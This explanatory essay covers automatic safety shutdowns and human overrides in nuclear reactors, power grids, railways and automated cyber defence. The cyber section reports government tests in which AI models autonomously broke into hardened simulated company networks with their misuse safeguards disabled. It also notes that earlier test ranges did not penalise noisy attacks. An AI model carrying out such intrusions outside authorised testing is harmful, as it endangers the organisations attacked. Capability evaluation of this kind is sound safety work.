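Nobody can undo a reactor meltdown or a train collision the way an exchange can cancel a trade. Engineers in nuclear power, electricity supply and railways have therefore built equipment that stops the process automatically when it detects danger, and people mostly decide when to restart it. Some of these devices are older than electronic trading, so there is a long record of how they work and fail.

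### How a reactor trips

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, which stops when control rods that absorb neutrons drop into the core. Engineers call this sudden shutdown a trip. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the American nuclear regulator, explains the trip system in one family of US reactors. The system has to keep the plant within safe limits during events expected at least once in the plant's life, such as a loss of outside electricity.

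Four separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure the same quantities, including power, pressure and the flow of cooling water. Each channel compares its readings with the limit for each quantity. The reactor shuts down automatically when the same quantity is beyond its limit in any two channels.

The manual describes a slow leak from a steam generator, the boiler in which the reactor's heat turns water into steam. Channel A first detects high pressure in the surrounding building, but the reactor keeps running because only one channel has reacted. Channel C then detects low pressure in the steam generator. The reactor still keeps running because the two channels have reacted to different quantities. When channel D also detects low pressure in the steam generator, C and D have detected the same condition, and their relays cut the current that keeps a set of circuit breakers closed.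 The breakers open and cut power to the magnetic devices that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core under their own weight within a few seconds.

The plant uses electricity to hold the control rods out of the core, so a complete loss of power to the shutdown system also trips the reactor. If only one of the system's four power supplies fails, the reactor keeps running, but some of the circuits then need a signal from only one more channel to trip it.

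### Why two out of four

A system with a single channel fails if that channel fails. Adding a second channel and letting either one trip the reactor makes a missed danger much less likely, but doubles the false trips. The table compares four arrangements, assuming each channel has a 1% chance of not working when the plant needs it, a 1% chance of giving a false signal at any given moment, and no faults in common with the others.

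| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

According to the manual, the fourth channel is there so that technicians can take one channel out of service for testing while the reactor is running and still have a two-out-of-three system. In a three-channel design, they put the channel under test into its tripped state, so a false signal from either of the others shuts the plant down.

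Real channels and breakers sometimes share faults. On 22 and 25 February 1983, both trip breakers at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open on the automatic signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to a part in both breakers that was excessively worn because of improper maintenance. If each breaker had failed independently once in 1,000 attempts, both would have failed together only about once in a million attempts.

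Operators tripped the reactor by hand on both occasions, and the second time it took them about 30 seconds. Their switch worked because it energised a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. In the design that the 2008 manual describes, the automatic signal operates both coils. A person on the loop made up for the machine's failure at Salem, but the operators had more time because the reactor was at low power.

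The limit on reactor power normally sits ten percentage points above the current level, up to a maximum of 106.5%. An operator raising power from 20% to full gets an alarm at 26% and must press a button for each channel to move the limit from 30% to 40%. The same happens at 36%, and so on. The limit falls automatically when power does, but a person has to act each time to loosen it. Citigroup's staff, by contrast, loosened a price threshold during the pandemic and left it that way for two years.

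Technicians need a key to disable one channel of a trip, and plants keep only one key for each type of trip so that nobody can disable two channels at once. Some bypasses that operators use during shutdown end automatically when power or pressure rises again.

### The first half hour

Finding the cause of an automatic shutdown can take much longer than the shutdown itself. At the Byron plant in Illinois in January 2012, a broken insulator cut one of the three phases of the outside power supply, but the detection equipment gave no fault signal. The reactor tripped about a second later because the voltage at two of its four main cooling pumps was too low, according to the Atomic Insights blog post *What does the “open phase condition” petition mean for US nuclear plants?*. The operators needed about eight minutes to diagnose the fault and disconnect the damaged supply.

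Nuclear designers assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first minutes after a fault. Safety analyses for many American reactors assume no operator action for the first 10 minutes, while German and British practice has been to assume none for 30 minutes. The AP1000, a newer American design that relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, can go 72 hours without operator action. Operators may still act earlier under these rules, but the plant must stay safe if they don't.

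The plant must also cool the fuel in that time, because the fuel keeps giving off heat, about 7% of full power immediately after a shutdown and about 1% several hours later. In a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output, 1% can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. A reactor is therefore in a safe state only when the rods are in and the fuel is still being cooled. At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed, and all three cores melted.

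### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, automatic equipment started emergency cooling, but the operators turned it down. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators had stopped, and the reactor had shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. A control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

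Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and began to replace the escaping water. But the instrument operators used to judge the amount of water showed a rising level, because steam was forming lower down and the stuck valve was at the top. Their training had warned them against filling the system completely, so less than five minutes into the accident they sharply reduced the emergency flow. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Nobody closed off the leak for over two hours, and about half of the core melted.

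The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. American plants afterwards gave operators written conditions for reducing emergency cooling, based on whether the water was safely below its boiling point. They also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms such as falling pressure without first identifying the fault.

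The Salem operators rescued the plant by tripping the reactor by hand when the automatic system failed to do so, while those at Three Mile Island made matters worse by cutting back cooling that had started automatically. Tripping a reactor unnecessarily loses some electricity, whereas wrongly stopping the cooling can destroy the reactor. It therefore makes sense to let any operator start a safety system and to make it much harder to stop one.

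Chernobyl shows that a shutdown can be dangerous. The control rods in that type of Soviet reactor had graphite sections below them, with water underneath when the rods were fully raised. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rods began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and at first increased the reaction there. On 26 April 1986, during a test, the crew had raised nearly all the rods. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods needed about 18 seconds to go in fully, and the power surged within the first few seconds.

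Experts still disagree about how far the Chernobyl reactor was already out of control when the operators pressed the emergency stop button. Inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Engineers had measured this effect in 1983 at a sister plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody had fixed it. Chernobyl's emergency stop was dangerous in the unusual conditions in which the operators used it, so emergency stops need testing in the conditions in which people will use them.

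### What a false trip costs

Regulators and operators usually count unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about 80% of a year. American reactors averaged several in the early 1980s and have averaged fewer than one in recent years. The NRC increases its scrutiny of a reactor that has more than three.

A false trip that shuts down a 1,000-megawatt plant for two days costs about $1.9 million in lost sales if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost roughly $1 billion. On those figures alone, tripping is worthwhile if the chance of such an accident is above about one in 500, so a well-set system will trip unnecessarily many times.

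Trips still carry some risk, because each one depends on the cooling systems working, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine trip. Plants therefore have good reason to avoid needless trips, as long as they do so by fixing faulty equipment rather than loosening limits.

### Relays and load shedding

Electricity grids have two main kinds of automatic protection. The first is the protective relay, which measures the current or voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker if the reading is dangerous. A short circuit can wreck a transformer in seconds or less. Relays on high-voltage lines typically disconnect a fault in about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for an operator to review the decision first.

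The second protects the whole grid when power stations fail. In European grids, the current completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Below a certain frequency, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, relays automatically cut off some customers in stages. Engineers call this load shedding. The Utility Regulator (2025) in Northern Ireland calls it "low frequency demand disconnection".

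In continental Europe, disconnection starts at 49 hertz with 5% of total demand, according to European Commission's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016), a draft of the rules that the EU adopted in 2017. Great Britain starts at 48.8 hertz. The continental scheme needs at least six steps and should have disconnected about half of all demand by 48 hertz. A country might spread them like this:

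| Frequency | Cut at this step | Total cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49.0 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 48.8 Hz | 9% | 14% |
| 48.6 Hz | 9% | 23% |
| 48.4 Hz | 9% | 32% |
| 48.2 Hz | 9% | 41% |
| 48.0 Hz | 9% | 50% |

A grid with 30,000 megawatts of demand might suddenly lose 4,000 megawatts of generation. The first step of automatic disconnection cuts demand by 1,500 megawatts, so the frequency falls more slowly. The second cuts another 2,700, for a total of 4,200. Supply now exceeds demand by 200 megawatts, and the frequency begins to recover. About one customer in seven has lost power, but the rest still have it, and operators can reconnect the others when they have found more generation.

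North American grids run at 60 hertz. NERC, which sets reliability standards for them, required in *Standard PRC-006-2 — Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* that load-shedding schemes cope with a shortfall of up to 25% of demand and that the frequency settle between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz.

A design handbook from the US Department of Defense considers it reasonable to cut almost all demand if necessary, because engineers can reconnect customers faster when the power plant is still running. In its example, a plant's generator has slowed to 58 hertz and can supply only 92 of the 120 megawatts demanded. Cutting 30 megawatts of demand leaves 2 to spare, which speeds the generator up again.

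### August 2003: an hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power after problems in Ohio had built up over an hour. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 2:14 p.m. without its operators noticing. BTW Media, citing the official chronology, reports that the grid was still within its operating limits almost an hour later. At 3:05 p.m. a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected. Other lines then carried more current, grew hotter, sagged and failed in turn.

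Neighbouring companies rang to report problems, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no alarms and believed their system was healthy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of its system around Cleveland, roughly a fortieth of what the region eventually lost.

Load shedding triggered by low frequency couldn't help at that stage, because Ohio's problem was overloaded lines and low local voltage, and the frequency across the eastern grid was nearly normal. So people had to decide whether to cut customers off. They had the time and authority to do it but did not know that they needed to.

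Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected the line between Sammis and Star, cutting a main path for power into northern Ohio. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) identifies this as the trigger for the wider collapse. The line had no short circuit, but its heavy current and low voltage matched the relay's settings for detecting a distant one. Within minutes, protection systems had disconnected lines and power stations across eight states and Ontario.

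NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming the trees, rather than a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. That is fair as a judgement of responsibility, but the missing alarms still explain why nobody used the hour available to act. The top recommendation of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) was compulsory reliability rules with substantial penalties. The rules had been voluntary until Congress made them compulsory in 2005.

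### April 2025: 27 seconds

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, and the final collapse was too fast for any operator to keep up with. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, introduces the final report by a panel of 49 experts. The panel's leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected, but its members included staff of the Spanish and Portuguese operators.

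The cause was too much voltage. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so the voltage rose whenever one cut its output or disconnected.

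In the half hour before the blackout, operators noticed two oscillations, with power and voltage swinging back and forth across the grid. They followed a procedure agreed between the French and Spanish operators, and it worked. But the procedure included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by a power engineer at Imperial College London, describes this overlooked interaction as a direct cause of the collapse.

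The times below come mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's press briefing, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as some wind and solar plants cut their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
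| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France have all disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

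The collapse took 27 seconds from the loss of the transformer, and the warning may have been even shorter. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds, according to the section of the report reproduced on a Spanish legal blog in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026). The overvoltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids was too brief to count as a voltage violation on the official incident scale, which records one only after 30 seconds.

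Spain's grid had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These are coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors. Operators had switched some of them off earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had no time to decide to switch on the rest and do it manually. The panel recommends that grid operators automate these reactors. Human approval seems least worth the delay for actions like switching on a shunt reactor, which have few drawbacks and are easy to reverse.

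### When protection spreads the collapse

Load shedding started at the intended frequency, and the panel found that it met the applicable requirements, but it made the voltage rise further. Disconnecting customers reduced the current on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, and the higher voltage caused more plants to disconnect. Spain's government had already suggested in June 2025 that load shedding might have contributed, according to WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The scheme responded only to frequency because its designers had expected a power shortage, not a voltage surge.

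The plants that disconnected were protecting their own equipment from overvoltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the others. In a hypothetical grid, five plants are set to disconnect at 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kilovolts, and the loss of each one adds 2 kilovolts. If the voltage reaches 436, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 438. The second and third then disconnect, which raises it to 442, and the last two follow. If all five were set to 450, the voltage would stay at 436 and all five would keep running. Each owner could defend its own setting as prudent. The high-frequency traders who paused on their own in the 2010 Flash Crash also protected themselves and left everyone else worse off.

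Not all of the Spanish settings were prudent, though. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules, and that the panel could not establish what caused most of the trips in the seconds after the transformer was lost. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass, and that others measured the voltage at the wrong place. So it isn't possible to say how much of the cascade came from devices working as intended and how much from devices that owners had set up wrongly.

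Spain's rules left little margin between the highest voltage allowed in normal operation and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Its 400-kilovolt grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The panel wants Spain to adopt the 420 limit, and plants to stay connected through short voltage spikes.

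In its own report, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) asked for a review of overvoltage settings. It also argued that events went beyond the usual design standard, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single component. As the grid's operator, it had an interest in that conclusion. According to Bialek, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings in April 2026 against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies over alleged "serious" ones.

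Protective devices at the French border did work well, separating Spain and Portugal from the rest of the continent within a few seconds. Apart from a small area of France, the other countries were hardly affected. Restarting was slow, and people did most of it. Portugal needed up to 12 hours and Spain up to 16, partly because several attempts to start isolated areas of Spain failed. The panel wants realistic tests of such restarts every three years.

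### Braking curves

A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour needs more than a kilometre to stop, so a driver who starts braking only on seeing a red signal may be far too late. Earlier signals warn the driver to slow down, but drivers sometimes miss them. Modern train protection systems therefore keep checking, all the way to the stopping point, that the train can still stop in time.

In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer on the train receives the distance the train may travel, along with speed limits and gradients. It uses these and the train's braking ability to calculate a braking curve, which gives the highest safe speed at each point before the stop. If the train goes too fast for its position, the driver hears a warning. If the driver doesn't slow down, the computer applies the normal brakes, and then the emergency brakes if those aren't enough.

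The table gives distances before the stopping point for a simplified train on level track. The train slows by 0.7 metres per second every second, its brakes take three seconds to take effect, and the warning comes five seconds before the computer applies the brakes.

| Speed | Warning | Automatic braking | Shortest stopping distance once the brakes work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 km/h | 1,770 m | 1,540 m | 1,410 m |
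| 120 km/h | 1,060 m | 890 m | 790 m |
| 80 km/h | 530 m | 420 m | 350 m |

After the warning sounds, the driver has five seconds to prevent automatic braking, but the train stays safe even if the driver does nothing. A driver who brakes properly never hears the warning. This keeps the driver involved and in practice, which supervisors of fully automatic systems often aren't, while the computer intervenes only when the driver has failed. It works because the computer can calculate the time to harm precisely from speed and distance.

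Positive Train Control (PTC), the American equivalent, also warns the driver and then stops the train. It uses satellite positioning, radio and an onboard track map. It is meant to prevent collisions, derailments caused by excessive speed, and trains entering track closed for work or running over wrongly set points.

### Fifty years to fit the brakes

The US National Transportation Safety Board asked for a study of automatic train control in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. Railways largely put off installing such systems for decades. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. That year Congress passed a law requiring positive train control,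 a form of automatic train control, by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. It later allowed railways until the end of 2020.

In the meantime, people died in accidents that PTC was designed to prevent. In December 2013 a New York commuter train took a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 82, killing four. In May 2015 an Amtrak train in Philadelphia took a 50-mile-an-hour curve at 106, killing eight, and in December 2017 another in Washington State took a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 78, killing three. GAO, Congress's auditor, attributed the delays to the complexity of a project that affected almost every part of railway operations.

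Positive train control (PTC) was running on all 57,536 required miles, across 41 railways, by 29 December 2020, according to the AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. The NTSB then dropped it from its list of most wanted improvements. The benefit is hard to measure because the accidents PTC is meant to prevent were already rare. The NTSB had counted more than 150 of them in about 50 years, or three a year, so several years without one would be encouraging but weak evidence that PTC works.

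PTC also has gaps. It did not prevent the derailment of a train carrying chemicals at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, because it doesn't monitor wheel bearings and the cause was an overheated one. In March 2024 a freight train in Pennsylvania hit the back of a stopped train while running under low-speed rules, which PTC did not enforce closely enough to prevent the collision.

Safety equipment that causes delays can also end up switched off, which makes its faults a safety problem. In July 2013 a Spanish train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela at almost 180 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 80, and about 80 people died. The operator had disconnected ETCS on that type of train the year before because of false stops and other faults. It is disputed whether ETCS would have prevented the accident, because the line's ETCS coverage ended a few kilometres before the curve.

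### Safe states, false stops and overrides

| | Reactors | Grids | Railways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe state | Rods in and cooling running | None for the whole grid, though cutting off part of it can save the rest | A stopped train, in most places |
| Cost of a false stop | A day or more of lost output | Customers without power, and possibly a cascade | Usually minutes of delay |
| Who may override | Any operator may trip the reactor, but bypasses need keys and written conditions | Engineers choose settings in advance, and relays act before operators can | A driver with the signaller's permission, at low speed |
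| Restart | Staff, after finding the cause | Operators, area by area | Driver and signaller |

Automatic shutdown is easiest on railways, because a train that stops by mistake is normally still safe and blocks only its own line. A stop in a burning tunnel is one exception. Reactors can also tolerate false stops as long as the cooling works. Grids are the hardest case, because a power plant that disconnects is itself safe but may endanger the others. In Spain, the individual plants reached a safe state but the country lost power.

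How operators can override automatic systems reflects these consequences. Under ETCS, a driver can pass a stop signal only after talking to the signaller, and the computer then holds the train to a low speed. The operators at Three Mile Island faced no such restrictions when they cut back the cooling.

No rival forced any of these fields to act faster. Engineers therefore had decades to test their designs, and regulators could insist on slow, reliable equipment without putting one company at a disadvantage. But it also meant that only accidents and laws pushed railways to install positive train control (PTC), and installation took 50 years from the first request.

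The Spanish grid had become faster without any competition for speed. Bialek points out that software-controlled electronic converters are replacing heavy spinning generators, and argues that Spain's controls had not kept up with the growth of wind and solar power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. The panel's list of causes also suggests that this claim is wrong. Portugal also had a high share of wind and solar power, but it already required its plants to help control voltage automatically, and had no voltage problem until Spain's reached it.

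## Automated response to cyberattacks

Unlike the electrical faults that trip a relay on a power line, intruders in a computer network change their methods and choose when to start, often at night or over a weekend. Defenders have therefore handed much of the first response to software, which can disconnect a suspect computer before anyone has read the alert.

### Slammer

Shortly before 5:30 a.m. Greenwich time on Saturday 25 January 2003, someone released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and it exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, tracked it partly by recording traffic to unused internet addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared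 with about every 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm released in 2001.

Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers. Growing from one to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take ten hours at Code Red's pace and little more than two minutes at Slammer's. Slammer slowed down after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the networks, but it still reached over 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Code Red would have grown by only about a fifth in the ten minutes an administrator might spend working out what was happening.

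The difference came from how the worms travelled. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before it could send itself there. Slammer fitted into a single message that needed no reply, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, and one sent 26,000 a second.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, reports that the worm's traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures and disrupted an emergency call centre in Washington State, although the worm was not designed to destroy anything. Many sites were blocking its messages within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable computer.

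Blocking was also unusually easy, because the worm used a channel that carried little other important traffic. If it had used the same channel as web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms had to be automatic because administrators could not respond in time. Two of the six researchers worked for a security company, Silicon Defense, but the best data on the first minutes came from a university network. The researchers also noted that Microsoft had published a fix in 2002, before the flaw became public.

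### Breakout times

In most intrusions, an attacker gets into one computer, perhaps with a stolen password, and then looks for a way into others that hold more valuable data or control the network. The breakout time is how long the attacker takes to get from the first computer to the next. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reports that breakout time averaged 29 minutes among criminal intrusions in 2025, down from about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds.

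If a company's night staff need ten minutes to pick up an alert and 30 minutes to investigate it, they finish 11 minutes after the average intruder has reached a second computer. They would be too late to stop the fastest intruder from doing so even if they saw the alert immediately.

The figures come from CrowdStrike's own cases, and the company sells software and services for stopping intruders quickly. An average can also fall because the mix of cases changes. Breakout time is an imperfect measure of how quickly an intruder does harm. An intruder who has reached a second computer may still need days to find anything worth stealing, and some intruders never need a second computer. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that took over employees' accounts by tricking people over the phone and began stealing data from online services in under five minutes.

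Some criminals specialise in breaking into systems and then pass the access on to others, such as ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The main reason is that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The 22 seconds therefore mostly measure how fast one program follows another, and they don't show how soon the second group does damage.

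In the same set of investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. A company that takes two weeks to detect an intruder would gain little from software that can respond in 22 seconds, unless the software also detects intruders sooner.

These numbers are hard to check against evidence from people who don't sell security. Slammer sent messages to addresses all over the internet, so university researchers could measure it, but an ordinary intrusion leaves its traces on the victim's own machines, where usually only the victim and the firm it hires see them.

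### AI models on a test network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has independently measured how well AI can attack by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 16 minutes.

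In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A length of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by so much that the test, which had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, could hardly measure them.

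AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has strong security settings and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

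The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had said that its earlier ranges did not penalise models for setting off alerts, so an easily detected attack could score as well as a stealthy one.

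The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is far longer than the breakout times of human criminals, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models had to find their own way through a hardened network and take control of its research systems. A security team that noticed the attack within a few hours would have had time to act. The test is therefore better evidence of the price of skilled attacks than of their speed. An attacker could run 100 such attempts at once for about $17,000. Nobody knows how many would succeed against real companies, but defenders would have to deal with all of them.

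### From alert to release

Suppose, in an invented case, that an intruder takes over an employee's laptop at 2 a.m.

| Time | Step | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:00:00 | Detection | The laptop runs a tool that copies stored passwords, which raises an alert |
| 2:00:20 | Confidence score | The laptop tries to log in to 40 other computers, and the two alerts together raise the score from 30% to 95% |
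| 2:00:21 | Pre-approved actions | The software looks up the company's list, which allows it to contain a laptop without asking if the score is above 90% |
| 2:00:25 | Containment | Other computers stop accepting connections from the laptop, and the software suspends the employee's account |
| 2:25 | Human review | An analyst on call reads the record and decides whether the attack was real |
| 3:10 | Release | The analyst reconnects the laptop after cleaning it, or sooner if the alarm was false |

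People wrote the list beforehand and decide on the release afterwards, but nobody takes part in the 25 seconds in between. Containment is therefore a pre-set limit followed by a step similar to cancelling a bad trade.

Microsoft's Defender security software includes a system of this kind, called automatic attack disruption. Jeffrey Appel, a security specialist who writes about Microsoft's products, explains that it combines alerts from several products before acting, to avoid disconnecting people over a false alarm. It can then contain a device by blocking all traffic to and from it, or restrict what a user's account can do.

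The blocking happens on the other computers. When the system contains an account, every computer that runs the software and supports the feature refuses certain kinds of connection from that account, as Appel describes. Containment therefore works even if an intruder with full control of a laptop switches off the security software on it, because the intruder can't so easily switch it off everywhere else.

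Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how administrators can reverse automatic responses. The incident page labels each contained device and suspended user, and an administrator can select one and release it. The history of automatic actions also has an "Undo" option for use after an investigation.

Administrators can also exclude particular accounts from automatic action. A company might exclude the accounts its administrators use in an emergency, but those are also the accounts most useful to an intruder. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes a less drastic option, which is to contain critical machines only partly, depending on their role in the network.

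A company deciding what to put on its pre-approved list might sort the possible actions by how easily staff can undo them.

| Action | How to undo it | What stays lost | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End a user's session | The user logs in again | Perhaps some unsaved work | Software |
| Contain a laptop | Release it | The employee's working time | Software |
| Suspend an account | Restore it | Time, and any automatic jobs that ran under the account | Software, with a few exceptions |
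| Contain a server | Release it | Whatever customers or staff needed from it in the meantime | Software for partial containment, a person for the rest |
| Wipe a computer | Restore a backup | Work since the last backup, and evidence of the attack | A person |

An action can be easy to reverse and still do permanent harm. A hospital can quickly reconnect a records server that was isolated, but a doctor may have needed a patient's allergy information while it was offline. The list of permitted automatic actions therefore has to take account of what each machine is for, as well as whether the action can be undone.

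### A hundred wrong containments a day

Suppose a company's software examines a million events a day, such as logins and programs starting, and ten of them are hostile. The software detects 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on just 0.01% of harmless ones. If it contains a computer after each alarm, then on an average day it contains about ten computers rightly (99% of 10) and 100 wrongly (0.01% of 999,990), so only about 9% of its containments are correct.

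Patriot had the same problem when the enemy fired few missiles, but hostile events are far rarer among a company's logins. Detecting more intruders barely helps, because catching all ten would still leave 100 false alarms. If the false-alarm rate also fell to a tenth, there would be ten wrong containments and ten right ones.

Requiring a second sign of trouble works better. Suppose the software also checks for a behaviour that accompanies 90% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. It then contains about nine computers a day rightly and one wrongly, but it misses about one attack a day instead of one every ten days. The improvement depends on the two signs being independent. An administrator who installs software on 40 machines late at night may well trigger both.

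Whether 100 wrong containments are too many depends on what each one costs. If there are ten wrong containments for every right one, automatic containment is worthwhile when stopping an intrusion saves more than ten times the cost of a wrong containment. Taking a laptop offline for an hour might cost $60, so the threshold is $600, and most serious intrusions cost far more. For an hour's outage of a server that earns $100,000 an hour, the threshold is $1 million. It might therefore make sense to let the same software isolate the laptop automatically but require human approval for the server, even if it is equally accurate on both.

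People also have to review the containments. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 110 a day takes 27.5 hours, a full day's work for three or four analysts. If 10 in every 11 turn out to be false alarms, the analysts may start releasing machines without looking closely.

Real volumes are much larger. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service processes 7 trillion events a day across all its customers. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 700 million false alarms a day. Its software instead selects about 14 million leads, or one event in 500,000. Spending a minute on each lead would still take about 29,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so AI systems sort the leads before human analysts see any. The service ends up sending customers about 36,000 warnings a year, or roughly 100 a day.

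CrowdStrike also says AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate that people do. It treats this as a sign of faster attacks, but a lead is only a reason to investigate, and some may come from employees' AI assistants doing unusual but legitimate things.

### 19 July 2024

False alarms disconnect computers a few at a time, but on 19 July 2024 an error by CrowdStrike itself disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, in little more than an hour. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

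CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it monitor nearly everything that happens on the computer, but also means that a fault can crash the whole machine. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike frequently sends out small files describing new behaviour for Falcon to detect. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but these files went to everyone at once.

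CrowdStrike published its root-cause analysis that August. In February 2024 it had introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the part of Falcon that fed the rules supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the first rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field and so never read it. The file sent out at 04:09 Greenwich time on 19 July contained a rule that needed that value. Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tool for checking such files had approved this one because of a separate bug.

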